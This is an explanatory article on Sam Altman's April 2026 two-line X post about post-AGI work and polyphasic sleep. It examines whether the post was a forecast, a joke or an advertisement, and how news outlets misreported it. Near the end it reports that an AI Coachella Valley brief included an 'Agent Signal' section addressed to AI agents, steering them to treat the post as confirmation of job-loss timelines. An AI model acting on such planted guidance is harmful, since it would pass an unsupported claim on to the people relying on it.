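# Sam Altman's April 2026 X post about work and economic collapse after AGI

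## The post of 26 April 2026 and its setting

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and whose stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. AGI means, roughly, AI that can do most or all intellectual work at least as well as people. On Sunday 26 April 2026, three days after OpenAI released its model GPT-5.5, Altman posted two lines on X. The first is a forecast that nobody will work after AGI and that the economy will collapse. In the second, someone announces that they are rearranging their sleep to work more because GPT-5.5 is too good to miss. Many news outlets reported the first line as Altman's own forecast. Other readers thought he was contrasting a common opinion with how people actually behave.

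Altman (2026) wrote no introduction to the two lines and named no speaker for either. The first reads "post-AGI, no one is going to work", followed by "and the economy is going to collapse". In the second, a first-person speaker is "switching to polyphasic sleep" because GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, is "so good" that they can't let themselves sleep for such long stretches "and miss out on working". Each line starts in lower case and has its own quotation marks, and no comment, link or picture follows them. The lines make up a single post, so a reader who sees only the first, without its quotation marks, has seen only half of what Altman published.

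The post's date and wording are firmly established. A copy on traeai.com shows 3:37 PM on 26 April and 706,000 views. The time is in UTC (8:37 AM in San Francisco), and the site saved its copy at 23:25 UTC, so the post drew those views in just under eight hours. X also encodes the posting time in each post's ID number, and this post's number corresponds to exactly 15:37 UTC. ProPakistani, a Pakistani news site, embedded the post in its report with the same wording, punctuation and date.

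Later accounts sometimes get the day wrong, probably because most reports came out on 27 and 28 April and often didn't specify when the post appeared. ProPakistani's article calls it "a recent post" in its running text, and Wombatech's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman is literally losing sleep over the technology*, a copy of a Times of India report, uses "earlier today". AI Coachella Valley's *Altman Warns AGI Could Collapse the Economy* (2026), a brief of 27 April, puts the post on 25 April, two days after the release of GPT-5.5 instead of three.

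### AGI, Codex and polyphasic sleep

AGI is the least settled term in the post. OpenAI defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which the economics blogger Noah Smith quotes in Noahpinion's *AI's big messaging pivot*. Smith points out that the word "most" leaves some room. By that definition, AGI could exist while people still did a good deal of paid work that machines did worse. The Times of India defines AGI more strictly, as an AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities in every domain. ProPakistani's definition is looser and requires only "a broad range of tasks" at or above the human level. The post's first line is a much bolder claim if AGI means an AI that does most jobs better than people than if it means one that does all of them better, and Altman did not indicate which he meant.

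OpenAI was using the term "AGI" less by then. Smith counted two uses in the statement of principles it published in April 2026, down from twelve in the 2018 version. He also noted that OpenAI had removed a clause about AGI from its agreement with Microsoft.

The second line is about Codex, which Fortune (2026) described as OpenAI's AI coding agent. A user gives it a software task, and it writes, runs and tests code with little supervision. GPT-5.5 is the model it runs on. GPT-5.5 had no special coding version, according to Romain Huet of OpenAI, whom Willison (2026), a software developer's blog, quoted on 25 April. Huet said that the company had merged Codex and the main model into one system with GPT-5.4. So "GPT-5.5 in codex" means the general model working in the coding tool, which people also use for much besides code. *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that more than 85% of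 the company's staff used Codex every week, across finance, marketing and communications as well as engineering. The finance team had used it to review 24,771 K-1 forms (US tax forms for income from partnerships), totalling 71,637 pages, and finished two weeks sooner than the year before.

Altman is one of those users. Fortune reported in February that he had written on X about building an app with Codex. He found this "very fun" until he asked Codex to suggest new features, and its ideas were good enough to make him feel useless and sad.

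Polyphasic sleep means sleeping in several short periods over 24 hours rather than one long one. The joke, if it is one, had a basis in what some programmers were already doing. An agent can work while its owner sleeps, but eventually it finishes, gets stuck or reaches the subscription's usage limit, and then it sits idle until morning. Generative AI for Curious People's *Agentphasic sleep* describes a developer, Matt Wiese, who scheduled his sleep around the five-hour window after which Claude Pro, a subscription from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, renews its usage allowance. He napped when the allowance ran out and went back to work when it renewed, a method he took from solo sailors, who sleep for less than half an hour at a time near busy shipping lanes.

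*Sam Altman's Most Honest Tweet*, published by MindStudio, a company that sells tools for building AI agents, treats the second line as a true account of how Altman slept. The only evidence for that is the line itself, and the quotation marks make it unclear whether the "i" is Altman.

### GPT-5.5

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on Thursday 23 April to paying subscribers of ChatGPT and Codex, and a day later to developers who build on its models. It called GPT-5.5 its "smartest and most intuitive to use model yet". Its main promise was that users could give the model a messy task with several parts and leave it to plan, use tools, check its own work and keep going. Goldman (2026) noted in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates* that the release came only six weeks after GPT-5.4. She also reported the company's figure of 4 million active Codex users, and more than 900 million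 weekly users of ChatGPT. She wrote that OpenAI presumably hoped these numbers would counter talk on social media that it had fallen behind Anthropic in competing for business customers.

OpenAI's benchmark table for GPT-5.5 is more mixed than its description of the model. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of long command-line tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 82.7%, up from 75.1% for GPT-5.4 and well ahead of the 69.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. On SWE-Bench Pro, where a model has to fix real problems reported in software projects, it scored 58.6%, less than a point above GPT-5.4 and below Claude Opus 4.7's 64.3%. On an internal OpenAI test of coding tasks that would take a person about 20 hours (the median estimate), the score rose from 68.5% to 73.1%. The Decoder (2026), a German AI news site, also found GPT-5.5 ahead on key benchmarks but not on every benchmark, and pointed out that developers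 would pay twice the old price. OpenAI defended the price by saying that the model needs fewer tokens, the small units of text by which AI companies charge, to do the same job.

The release page reports a GDPval result that bears on the first line of the post. In GDPval, graders compare a model's work with that of human professionals on well-specified tasks from 44 occupations, and GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of the time. A job involves more than well-specified tasks, so this figure is not the share of office work that AI can now take over, though someone who reads it that way will not find the first line far-fetched. GPT-5.4 had already scored 83.0% without replacing the staff of any office.

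The second line has relatives on the same page. OpenAI printed a remark by an engineer at the chip maker NVIDIA, who had early access and said that losing GPT-5.5 felt "like I've had a limb amputated". Pietro Schirano, who runs the company MagicPath, told OpenAI there was "almost a sense of respect" in working with it. Exaggerated devotion was thus part of how OpenAI was selling the model that week, and a line about giving up a night's sleep for it fits in well. (That it may be an advertisement is one of the competing readings of the post.)

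OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.5 as its best model, first with GPT-6 Astra and then with later versions of GPT-6.

### The month of the post

Altman wrote the two lines at the end of a crowded month for him and for OpenAI:

- 6 April: OpenAI published a 13-page policy paper on how governments should prepare for much more capable AI. Its proposals include a public wealth fund and trials of a four-day working week.
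- 10 April: An attacker struck Altman's home in San Francisco. Altman published a post on his own site the same day (the April blog post), in which he called fear and anxiety about AI justified.
- 23 April: OpenAI released GPT-5.5.
- 25 April: OpenAI published a study of which American jobs AI is likely to change.
- 26 April: Altman posted the two lines on X, and OpenAI published a statement of principles under his name.

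Altman and his company had therefore been raising the subject of economic upheaval for weeks. Lagonsin (2026), in *OpenAI warns of AI shock & calls for public debate*, reported that the policy paper was meant to start a public discussion, and that Altman gave the accelerating pace of progress as the main reason for it. Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a 'New Deal'*, reported that some critics thought the paper was a cover for "regulatory nihilism". Altman's house was then attacked, more than once according to *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang*, an issue of the weekly AI newsletter Transformer, which also mentions a fierce debate afterwards over the rhetoric of AI safety. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* found it strange that a man who had once written of AI as possibly the greatest threat to humanity's existence now wanted everyone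 to calm down. After these events, a reporter who saw the words "the economy is going to collapse" under Altman's name had some reason to take them at face value.

The two documents that OpenAI published on the weekend of the post point the other way. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), dated the day before the post, sorts 921 occupations, covering about 148 million American jobs, by whether AI can do a good share of the tasks, whether the work still needs a person at its centre, and whether demand would grow if the service got cheaper. It put around 18% of the jobs at relatively high risk of automation, while 24% were likely to be reorganised, 12% could grow, and 46% faced less immediate change. OpenAI added that these shares were not predictions of job losses. They also describe AI that cannot yet "install wiring" or "repair a pipe", so they are a poor guide to a world after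 AGI. Still, the study forecasts nothing like an end to all work.

The statement of principles is closer to the post in time and subject. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) promised "universal prosperity" and imagined widespread flourishing at a level that is hard to picture today. But he added that governments "may need to consider new economic models" if everyone is to share in the gains, and that a good outcome "is not guaranteed". His X post announcing the principles, reproduced in ForkLog's *Altman Outlines Five OpenAI Principles for Achieving 'Universal AI Benefit'*, has a higher ID number than the two-line post, and the difference corresponds to about eight hours and twenty minutes. So Altman posted a forecast of collapse in quotation marks in the morning, San Francisco time, and a promise of prosperity in his own voice at about five in the afternoon. The contrast is only modest evidence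 of what he believed, because a chief executive would not admit in a company manifesto that he expected ruin. Still, it would be odd for him to post both on the same Sunday and mean both.

### Whether Altman explained himself

Altman seems never to have explained what he meant. No reply by him under the post has come to light, nor has any later explanation. Neither ProPakistani nor the Times of India quotes one, and MindStudio's article notes that he "didn't editorialize". A short answer deep in the replies may have gone unnoticed, though reporters would have had good reason to use it. Those who saw irony in the post inferred it from the wording. The Innermost Loop's newsletter *Welcome to April 27, 2026* (2026), for example, reads the post as mocking the prediction that nobody will work.

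The subtitle of MindStudio's article mistakenly has Altman calling the line about sleep the most honest thing he had ever said. The body of the article attributes that remark to another X user, Cheyen Jiao, who was commenting on Altman.

Altman later returned to both subjects, but not to the post itself. On 5 May Altman (2026) again praised GPT-5.5 in Codex, this time for tasks other than coding and without quotation marks. According to Neowin's *Sam Altman says OpenAI doesn't want to replace you with AI*, he wrote on X at about the same time that "jobs doomerism" was probably wrong in the long term. Tangermann (2026), in *Sam Altman Says Even the Power of AI Will Never Lead to...*, reported that Altman told the podcast *Relentless* in July that he expected people to be "much busier" after superintelligence than they had thought they were supposed to be. The last two remarks contradict the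 first line of the April post, and the July one nearly restates the second.

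## Whether the wording reads as a prediction, a joke or an advertisement

Altman never explained the post, so its two lines are the closest evidence of what he meant. Readers have taken them in three ways. The literal reading is that the first line is Altman's own forecast that AGI will end paid work and wreck the economy. ProPakistani (2026) read it this way and connected it with his "long-running belief" that AGI could transform how society functions. The ironic reading is that he is repeating an opinion other people hold, to contrast it with how people with a powerful new tool actually behave. The promotional reading is that the post advertises the new GPT-5.5. Telecomlive's *‘I can’t afford to sleep’*, a short item about the second line, described Altman as "eager to advertise" the model.

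The literal and ironic readings are incompatible, because Altman either was or was not asserting the first line. The promotional reading is about his purpose and is compatible with either, since a company can advertise with a sincere claim or a joke.

### Four features of the text

The quotation marks are the biggest problem for the literal reading. Someone making a forecast on X doesn't need them, and Altman used none when he praised the same product on 5 May. Quotation marks around a whole sentence usually show that somebody says it, or might say it, and leave open whether the writer agrees. But Altman put them around both lines, so if they show that he wasn't speaking for himself in the first, they show the same about the second, which MindStudio took as a fact about his life.

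The lack of a named speaker supports the literal reading more than anything else in the text, because it leaves the account holder's name as the only one in view. But commonly voiced opinions have no single author, and people often put them in quotation marks without a source. An advertiser quoting a happy customer would normally name the customer, as OpenAI did with the testimonials on its release page. Anonymous praise makes a weak testimonial, though it may still work as hype.

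Wombatech's copy of the Times of India report described the statements as "deliberately contradictory", yet it also reported that Altman had predicted economic collapse. One person could believe both lines, since the first is about the time after AGI and the second is about April 2026. He could even be working harder now because he expects no work later. The lines clash only if today's behaviour is some guide to the world after AGI. Still, Altman put them together with nothing in between, presumably for a reason. An ironic reading would explain why, since the sleepless programmer is a counterexample to the forecast. The order also fits this reading, because the Codex line looks like a punchline when it comes last. If it came first, the pair would look like an argument that a very good tool leads to the end of work.

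The second line is hard to believe as an announcement, because hardly anyone gives up normal sleep for software, but it exaggerates a habit that some programmers report. Generative AI for Curious People mentions Wes McKinney, the creator of the data analysis library pandas, who slept seven or eight hours a night until coding agents led him to sleep two hours less. It also quotes a developer, Dev Shah, who wrote that only Claude Code and Codex "hitting limits" could put him to sleep. Either a parody or an advertisement would exaggerate a real habit like this. The first line exaggerates too, since most people who worry about jobs wouldn't go as far as "no one." Because both lines exaggerate in the same breezy tone, a reader who takes the second as a joke has some reason to suspect that the first is one too.

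None of the four features counts for much against the promotional reading, mainly because that reading requires so little. The second line praises a product by name, and Altman runs the company that sells it. But the promotional reading fits irony better than a sincere forecast. A warning of economic collapse would be odd in an advertisement, even if it implies that the technology is powerful. A joke about people who would rather work with Codex than sleep promotes Codex and may also reassure those who fear for their jobs. MindStudio denied that the post was a PR move and called it "revealed preference", an economists' term for what people's choices, as opposed to their statements, show about their wants. But the post is itself a statement. Altman's actual sleeping hours would be evidence of revealed preference, and nobody has published them.

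### Irony as an echo

Philosophers distinguish between using an expression and mentioning it. Someone who says that the economy is growing uses the word "economy" to talk about the economy, while someone who says that "economy" has seven letters mentions the word to talk about the word itself. The distinction also applies to whole sentences. A worried economist who says "the economy is going to collapse" is using the sentence, but a person who says "people keep telling me that the economy is going to collapse" is repeating it and may not believe it.

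The anthropologist Dan Sperber and the linguist Deirdre Wilson built a theory of irony on this distinction. Traditionally, irony is defined as saying one thing and meaning the opposite. In *Irony and the Use-Mention Distinction* (1981), Sperber and Wilson argued that an ironist instead mentions a thought, echoing someone who holds it or might hold it, while showing that they find it foolish or out of place. Their examples are remarks that one person might make to another when a downpour catches them both. Calling the weather lovely fits the traditional definition well enough. But the speaker might also say, in the same sour tone, that it seems to be raining, which is true, or ask whether her companion remembered to water the flowers, a question with no obvious opposite. According to Sperber and Wilson, all three remarks express an attitude to the words rather than to the weather.

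If Altman was being ironic, what he meant depends on which account of irony is right. On the traditional definition, he would mean the opposite of the first line, perhaps that everyone will work after AGI and the economy will boom. On the echoic account, he need only think that the forecast sounds silly next to what people are doing with Codex. So we can't infer his own forecast from the irony alone.

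Applying the account to the post means asking whose opinion Altman would be echoing. Sperber and Wilson (1998), in *Irony and relevance*, allowed for vague sources, such as imaginary thoughts and general hopes and norms. Their contrast between hopes and gloomy expectations bears directly on the post's first line. A speaker can always echo a common hope, because everyone wants things to go well, but a gloomy expectation works as irony only if speaker and hearer can both attribute it to somebody in particular. Suppose John reaches the semi-final of a tennis tournament, and Mary remarks that he certainly went out early. Friends who had expected him to lose in the first round will understand the remark, but if nobody had expected or wanted that, it won't work as irony.

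The first line is a very gloomy forecast, and to interpret it readers have to know who has been predicting collapse. In April 2026, anyone who followed the argument about AI and jobs could easily tell. For readers who hadn't followed it, the obvious candidate was Altman himself, because his name was above the post. This may explain many of the literal readings.

Altman also had to show that he was distancing himself from the thought in the first line. A speaker can do this with tone of voice, but he had only punctuation and the arrangement of the lines. The quotation marks show that he was mentioning the first line, but not whether he agreed with it, since people also quote what they agree with. The second line shows his distance by describing someone for whom better AI means more work, which makes the claim that no one will work look foolish.

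Finally, to recognise the post as ironic, a reader must already know roughly what Altman thinks. Sperber and Wilson pointed out in 1981 that, without a special intonation, people need to know the speaker's opinion before they can recognise irony. Someone standing in the same rain as the speaker will understand the remark about lovely weather, but someone at the other end of a long-distance call will take it at face value. Readers who thought Altman expected people to go on working would see a joke in the post, while readers who remembered his warnings about jobs would see another warning, and he had said things that supported both views. Inferring from the post's irony that Altman is optimistic about work is therefore nearly circular, because the reader needed some such belief to find the irony.

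*Echo and Mention in the Dan Sperber and Deidre Wilson's Theory of Irony*, a paper in *Linguistische Berichte*, objects that the echoic account's notion of an echo is too broad, because it covers imagined utterances and thoughts, and that its use is ad hoc. The objection is weaker here than in most cases, because Altman's quotation marks show that he is mentioning the words, and enough people have predicted mass unemployment that nobody needs to invent a source. A rival theory holds that the ironist pretends to be someone who would say such a thing seriously. Popa-Wyatt (2014) notes that both theories treat irony as the expression of an attitude. Pretence seems to describe the second line better, since it is in the first person and sounds like a character, the programmer who has lost all sense of proportion. Under both theories, Altman is not asserting the line.

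### How often readers miss sarcasm in writing

If the post was a joke, Altman may have thought that everyone would get it. In *Egocentrism over e-mail*, Kruger, Epley and colleagues (2005) ran five experiments comparing how well people convey tone in writing with how well they think they do. In the best-known comparison, students sent a partner short serious or sarcastic statements on everyday subjects, either by e-mail or as a voice recording. Senders expected their partners to recognise the intended tone about 78% of the time in both media. Listeners recognised it roughly three times in four. E-mail readers got 56% right, when guessing would have given 50%, but believed they had got about 90% right.

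Kruger and colleagues attributed the senders' overconfidence to egocentrism. Someone who writes something sarcastic "hears" the sarcasm while writing and finds it hard to imagine the words without it. According to Pollmann and Roos, participants in another of the experiments e-mailed five jokes to someone else and greatly overestimated how funny the recipient would find them.

People who only know what a speaker meant make the same mistake. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) describes four experiments by the psychologist Boaz Keysar in which participants read conversations that ended in an ambiguous remark. Participants who had private information that made the remark sarcastic were more likely to think that the addressee would notice the sarcasm. *Lifting the curse of knowing* (2021) describes a later version with a voicemail, in which the speaker can't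 think of a better way to spend Tuesday evenings than a dancing class. Readers who knew that the class had been dull tended to overestimate how clear the sarcasm would be to the person who got the message. Many of those who find the irony of Altman's post obvious know his views well, so they may also overestimate how clear it is to others.

Nobody seems to have repeated the e-mail experiment exactly. The FLoRA Replication Atlas' page on attempts to repeat findings from the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, which published the experiment, has no entry for it. Later research on related questions is mixed. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *You're Joking*, three studies at Chatham University found that people have great difficulty detecting sarcasm in e-mails and texts. Some readers took friendly teasing as hostile, and others took a caustic remark as praise.

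Pollmann and Roos (2025), in *“I get u”*, studied real messages and came to the more cheerful conclusion that people rarely misread the tone of everyday ones. They asked people to choose a friend's reply to an invitation and rate how positive it had seemed, from 1 to 9, and asked the friend how positive it was meant to be. In 171 pairs, the averages were 7.25 for receivers and 7.39 for senders. In a second study of 61 pairs who had exchanged e-mails at work or in education, they were 7.07 and 6.92. In both studies, they could rule out an average gap of more than half a point.

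That conclusion is somewhat stronger than the numbers support. Averages can match even when many individuals misread each other, if their errors cancel out. The correlation between a sender's rating and the receiver's was only 0.33 for texts and 0.38 for e-mails, where 1 would be a perfect match. Most of the messages were also friendly and between people who knew each other, and a rating of how positive a message is doesn't show whether anybody missed a joke. The study is a good reason not to assume that people misread everything online, but it doesn't overturn the finding about sarcasm.

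The tone of Altman's post was easier to judge than a bare sentence in an e-mail would be, because it had quotation marks and a second line. But hundreds of thousands of strangers saw it, which made it harder to judge than a text to a friend. No experiment has measured how often readers misjudge tone under those conditions. The findings do show that readers often miss sarcasm in writing and still feel sure of their interpretation, so the number of outlets that reported a forecast of collapse is poor evidence that Altman made one.

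### The best case for the literal reading

People sometimes put their own words in quotation marks, for example to set off a slogan or a thought they have caught themselves having. A smoker might post "these things are going to kill me" and "has anyone got a light?" as two quoted lines with no named speaker. The lines conflict and the post is a joke, but the smoker may still believe the first one. Altman could have been laughing at himself in the same way, as someone who expects AGI to end work but can't stop working. He does voice unease about his own product in public, as in the February post where he said that Codex had made him feel useless and sad, which Fortune treated as a sincere admission.

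On the echoic account, Altman could have believed half of the first line while finding its usual form overblown. Sperber and Wilson regard irony as an attitude that shades into other attitudes. Their example is Mark Antony in Shakespeare's *Julius Caesar*, who sounds more ironic each time he repeats that Brutus is an honourable man.

Even so, the smoker comparison doesn't justify reporting the first line as a forecast. Joking about your own fear doesn't show how likely you think the outcome is, and Altman may have written "no one" and "collapse" only to make the joke work.

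The text also doesn't show whether the two lines have one imagined speaker or two, which determines the target of the joke. The programmer makes the pessimist look foolish if they are two people, but if they are the same person, the joke is on people in AI who predict the end of work and then work all night, and Altman might well count himself among them. The wording doesn't show whether he thought the forecast was false, exaggerated or merely early, either. The quotation marks and the contrast make it unlikely that he was plainly announcing a collapse, but the things he wrote and said without quotation marks are better evidence of what he did expect.

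## How news outlets in different countries reported the post

A number of websites reported that Altman had forecast an economic collapse, but only a few newsrooms seem to have written about the post themselves. Most of the known coverage comes from India and Pakistan. The Times of India ran a story, as did ProPakistani (*Sam Altman Shares Chilling AGI Prediction*, 2026). The News International, a Pakistani daily, apparently ran one too. No copy has been found, but a blog article from AI Domain News, *OpenAI CEO Predicts AI Economic Collapse* (2026), cites the newspaper as its source. The blog's publisher says that AI tools helped to draft the article.

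The remaining coverage is commentary or repeats existing material. *The Looming Threat of AGI*, an undated blog article, discusses unemployment based only on the post's first line. The coverage also includes a regional brief from California, a software company's blog, a newsletter and two items on Telecomlive, an Indian trade site. No international news agency or broadcaster is known to have reported on the post. The only known text about it in a language other than English is a short Chinese summary that traeai.com attached to its copy of the post by Altman (2026).

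| Outlet | Country | Date (2026) | Headline claim | What survived of the post | Treatment of the first line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times of India, copied in full by Wombatech | India | Undated copy | Altman is losing sleep over technology he says will "collapse" the economy | Both lines, without Altman's own marks | Prediction at the top, contradiction and irony further down |
| Telecomlive, shortened copy of the same story | India | Undated | The same | Both lines, without his marks | Prediction only |
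| Telecomlive, item on sleep | India | Undated | Altman explains his move to polyphasic sleep | Second line only, mostly paraphrased | Absent |
| ProPakistani | Pakistan | 27 April | A "chilling" prediction that work may disappear | Both lines, with his marks in the embedded post only | Forecast based on a long-held belief |
| The News International, as retold by AI Domain News | Pakistan (newspaper) | April | Altman predicts collapse but can't stop working (the blog's headline) | Both lines, without his marks | Forecast, with irony in his behaviour |
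| AI Coachella Valley | United States | 27 April | Altman warns that AGI could collapse the economy | First line only, without his marks | Warning |
| *The Looming Threat of AGI* | Not given | Undated | AGI is a threat and Altman has concerns | First line only, without his marks | Warning |
| MindStudio | Not given | The following week | Altman's "most honest tweet" | Both lines, described as quotes | A "narrative" that his behaviour contradicts |
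| Generative AI for Curious People | Not given | Undated | Sleep in the age of coding agents | Both lines, without his marks | Quoted without comment |
| Chinese summary of Altman's post | Not given | 26 April | None | Both lines paraphrased, above the full post | Possible outcome of AGI |

Ten items are too few for percentages or for comparing one country's press with another's. They aren't independent either, because two are the same Times of India story and at least one more probably derives from it. Digit and NewsBytes, two Indian technology outlets, are missing from the table, and others may well be too. A search also favours pages that contain the search terms, so a columnist who got the joke and never mentioned "collapse" would be hard to find. Such commentary did exist, since the newsletter The Innermost Loop read the post as mockery. The sample is still large enough to show several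 ways in which the post's meaning changed as it was reported.

### Where the quotation marks went

Altman put both lines of his post in quotation marks, so an exact quotation of the first line needs two sets, one for the reporter and one for Altman. Every article uses only one set in its running text. Readers of a news story naturally take that to mean Altman said the words himself, but on X the marks suggested that he was quoting a remark. An outlet could therefore copy every word correctly and still present an opinion he was quoting as his own, without meaning to.

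Generative AI for Curious People quoted both lines of the post in full, kept Altman's lower-case letters and gave the right date. But it put "Sam Altman posted on X" between the lines, so they read as one man talking about the economy and then about his sleep. Its subject, programmers' sleep, gave no particular reason to check who was speaking in the first line.

MindStudio explained that the lines were quotations, writing that Altman had posted "two quotes side by side", and treated the first as a "narrative" for which OpenAI was largely responsible. Its subtitle says Altman tweeted that "someone" had switched to polyphasic sleep, but does not identify the person. The article itself attributes the switch to Altman, although further down he is only "considering" it. MindStudio also changed "GPT-5.5 in codex" to "GPT-5.5 and Codex", which makes the model and the tool it runs in sound like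 two separate products.

### The Times of India's two readings

The Times of India interprets the post both literally and ironically. Its headline attributes the claim of collapse to Altman with the words "he says". The opening reports that he "predicted economic collapse" in a world "hit by mass unemployment", a phrase that is not in the post. After quoting both lines, however, the paper says Altman seems to have made two "deliberately contradictory statements", the first "echoing the popular doomer fear" that AGI will make human work obsolete.

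This is very close to the echoic account of irony. If that paragraph is right, the headline is wrong, and The Times of India did not reconcile the two. Perhaps the desk wrote the headline and opening for their news value and the reporter then looked more closely at the wording, but this can't be confirmed from the article.

The newspaper was also ironic about only the first half of the post. It took the second line as a confession, with Altman "admitting" that he would give up sleep to use the technology more. At the end of the article, the newspaper asked readers in a poll how they felt about polyphasic sleep as "adopted by Altman", now treating the second line as a fact about his life while still treating the first as an opinion.

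The story's remark about irony doesn't necessarily mean the newspaper thought Altman was joking. It found it "hard to miss" that the man building the technology that will supposedly end work can't stop working. That irony lies in his situation, and it is strongest if he was serious, because he then sincerely expects work to end and still works through the night. AI Domain News also called the irony "impossible to ignore" while insisting throughout that Altman meant his forecast.

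Two smaller choices by The Times of India also encouraged a literal reading. It introduced the second line with "In another statement", which makes a single post sound like two announcements. It also made the first line look like another forecast by following the quotations with Altman's 2025 prediction that AGI could arrive by 2030 and with criticism of AGI as a goal or a concept from Peter Steinberger, who created the software agent Moltbot, and Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic.

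The story's publication date is uncertain. The writer said Altman posted "earlier today", but the post went up at 9:07 p.m. on Sunday in India. Either the newspaper published the story before midnight or the writer used the phrase loosely.

Telecomlive then republished the beginning of the story in the newspaper's own sentences. Its version includes the headline, the prediction of collapse, a definition of AGI and both quotations, followed by a link to read more. The next sentence in the full story, about deliberately contradictory statements, is missing. Telecomlive probably cut the story for length, but it removed the only passage that corrected the headline, so its version reads as an ordinary report of a forecast.

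Telecomlive's other item covered only the second line of the post. It reported that Altman "wants to switch" to polyphasic sleep out of fear of missing out on his company's latest tool. The headline quotes him as saying "I can't afford to sleep", but the person in the post can't afford to sleep "for such long stretches". Readers of this item would have seen Altman eagerly promoting a product, without the forecast of economic collapse. The shortened news story included the forecast and made his change in sleep a seemingly unrelated detail.

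### ProPakistani and the long-running belief

ProPakistani's article is the only one of the news reports that shows both lines of the post with their marks, so its readers had the best chance of working out the post for themselves. However, the text around the embedded post doesn't suggest that the marks might matter.

ProPakistani opened its article by saying that Altman had shared a "bold view" of the future, then quoted most of the first line word for word as what he "wrote". It went on to present the line as a conviction, saying that the comments reflected his "long-running belief" that AGI could transform how society functions. Altman has long believed this, as have most people who run AI companies. But someone can think that AGI will transform society and also think that people will keep working and grow richer, so the belief is not evidence that Altman expects collapse. ProPakistani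 cited no earlier remark in which he predicted it.

The strength of Altman's claim varies a good deal within ProPakistani's short article. Altman wrote that no one is going to work, but the headline says that work "may disappear" and doesn't mention the economy collapsing. The article ends by saying only that his remarks "suggest he expects its long-term impact to be significant", which hardly anyone would dispute. A writer who was sure that Altman had predicted economic collapse would probably have ended with a stronger statement. The hedging may mean that ProPakistani found the line hard to believe, in which case it could have told its readers.

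One reader commenting under the article replies as if Altman had been serious. The reader finds it funny that he hasn't replaced himself with AI, and refuses to trust what a chief executive says. One comment is weak evidence about the audience in general, but it shows that someone could have the complete post on the page, punctuation included, and still think a businessman was overselling his product.

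### From "wrote" to "predicted" to evidence

The verbs used in the coverage differed in what they implied about Altman's state of mind. "Altman wrote that the economy is going to collapse" leaves open the possibility that he was joking. "Altman predicted" rules that out because it means he expected a collapse, and "Altman warned" adds that he was worried about it and wanted others to act. All three verbs appear in the coverage, often within a few lines of each other, but the post doesn't reveal enough about what Altman was thinking to justify "predicted" or "warned".

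AI Domain News wrote that Altman "openly predicted" the collapse, "did not hold back" and "stated plainly" what other technology leaders avoid saying. The blog took his bluntness as a sign of what OpenAI knows internally. It called the statement "a near-term projection" from someone with deep visibility into the pace of development, although the post's first line gives no date, only the condition "post-AGI". The blog also said Altman was "cutting back on sleep", but the post's second line refers to polyphasic sleep, which needn't involve sleeping less.

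In a section presented as clarifying Altman's meaning, the AI Domain News blog attributes the phrase "mass employment" to his original post, where it doesn't appear. The blog notes that the phrase makes no sense beside a forecast that no one will work, and explains that he must have meant mass displacement from jobs. The phrase is probably an error for "mass unemployment", the Times of India's own description of the scenario, introduced somewhere between that story and the blog. This can't be confirmed without The News International's text, and the error may have been the blog's own. In either case, checking Altman's post would have caught it.

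*The Looming Threat of AGI* probably comes from the same source. It credits GPT-5.5 with improvements in reasoning, coding, scientific research, speed, efficiency and safety, the same six qualities as in the Times of India's story and in nearly the same order, and it also mentions mass unemployment. It leaves out the contradiction and the second line. Instead, it says Altman voiced "apprehensions" and warned that the "societal fabric could fray" as millions lose their jobs, but he wrote nothing like this in the post. The article then discusses truck drivers, diagnostics, universal basic income and retraining in response to concerns that it had largely invented for him.

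AI Coachella Valley, which covers a desert region of southern California, published a brief the day after the post appeared. It quoted only the first of the post's two lines and said the "warning connects directly" to the policy paper OpenAI had published on 6 April, although the post mentions no paper. A closing section headed "Agent Signal", apparently written for AI agents, recommends that agents following the local workforce treat the post and the paper together as evidence that the timeline for job losses has moved from speculative to "operationally acknowledged by OpenAI leadership".

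The Chinese summary on traeai.com loses the post's irony, even though the full text, including the quotation marks, is on the same page. It describes Altman as discussing the effects of AGI on work and the economy and adjusting his sleep because of GPT-5.5. Its main points include the possibility that the post-AGI era will bring universal idleness and economic collapse, which is more cautious than the blogs' treatment of collapse. It also adds a lesson found in neither line of the post, that technical progress is changing how individuals manage their time. The summary treats both lines as literal information, as programs that summarise thousands of posts tend to do.

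These retellings can't corroborate one another, because a writer who paraphrases the Times of India's opening has not checked it. Outlets also tend to strengthen remarks that aren't gloomy. In July, Altman told a podcast that he didn't "expect AI to change" society's failure to reach a four-hour working week. In the headline on Tangermann's report, this became a claim that AI would "never" lead to a shorter working week.

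### What a misleading headline does to readers

It is unclear whether readers who reached the paragraph about contradiction in the Times of India's story came away with the headline's claim or the correction. *The effects of subtle misinformation in news headlines* (2014), by the psychologists Ullrich Ecker, Stephan Lewandowsky and two colleagues, reports two experiments that tested something similar, using headlines that mislead without being plainly false.

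In the first experiment, participants read factual articles and opinion pieces. Each article's text stayed the same, but some participants saw a headline that matched its main point and others saw one that stressed a secondary point. One factual article reported that burglaries had risen by 0.2% over the past year and fallen by 10% over the past decade, and its headline was about either the rise or the fall. The researchers then tested what participants remembered and concluded.

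In factual articles, a misleading headline made it harder for readers to remember details it didn't mention, but it didn't distort their conclusions. Those who saw the headline about rising burglaries still expected the rate to fall. In opinion pieces, a misleading headline did distort readers' conclusions. An article on genetically modified food included expert opinion that the food was safe, but readers who saw a headline about long-term health risks expected more harm to public health than the article justified.

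The second experiment added a photograph of one of the people in each story. The headline and opening paragraph affected readers' impressions of the face even when they described someone else. Ecker and colleagues suggested that a headline steers readers towards one interpretation before they start on the text, and that readers then have trouble revising their memory when the text doesn't support it.

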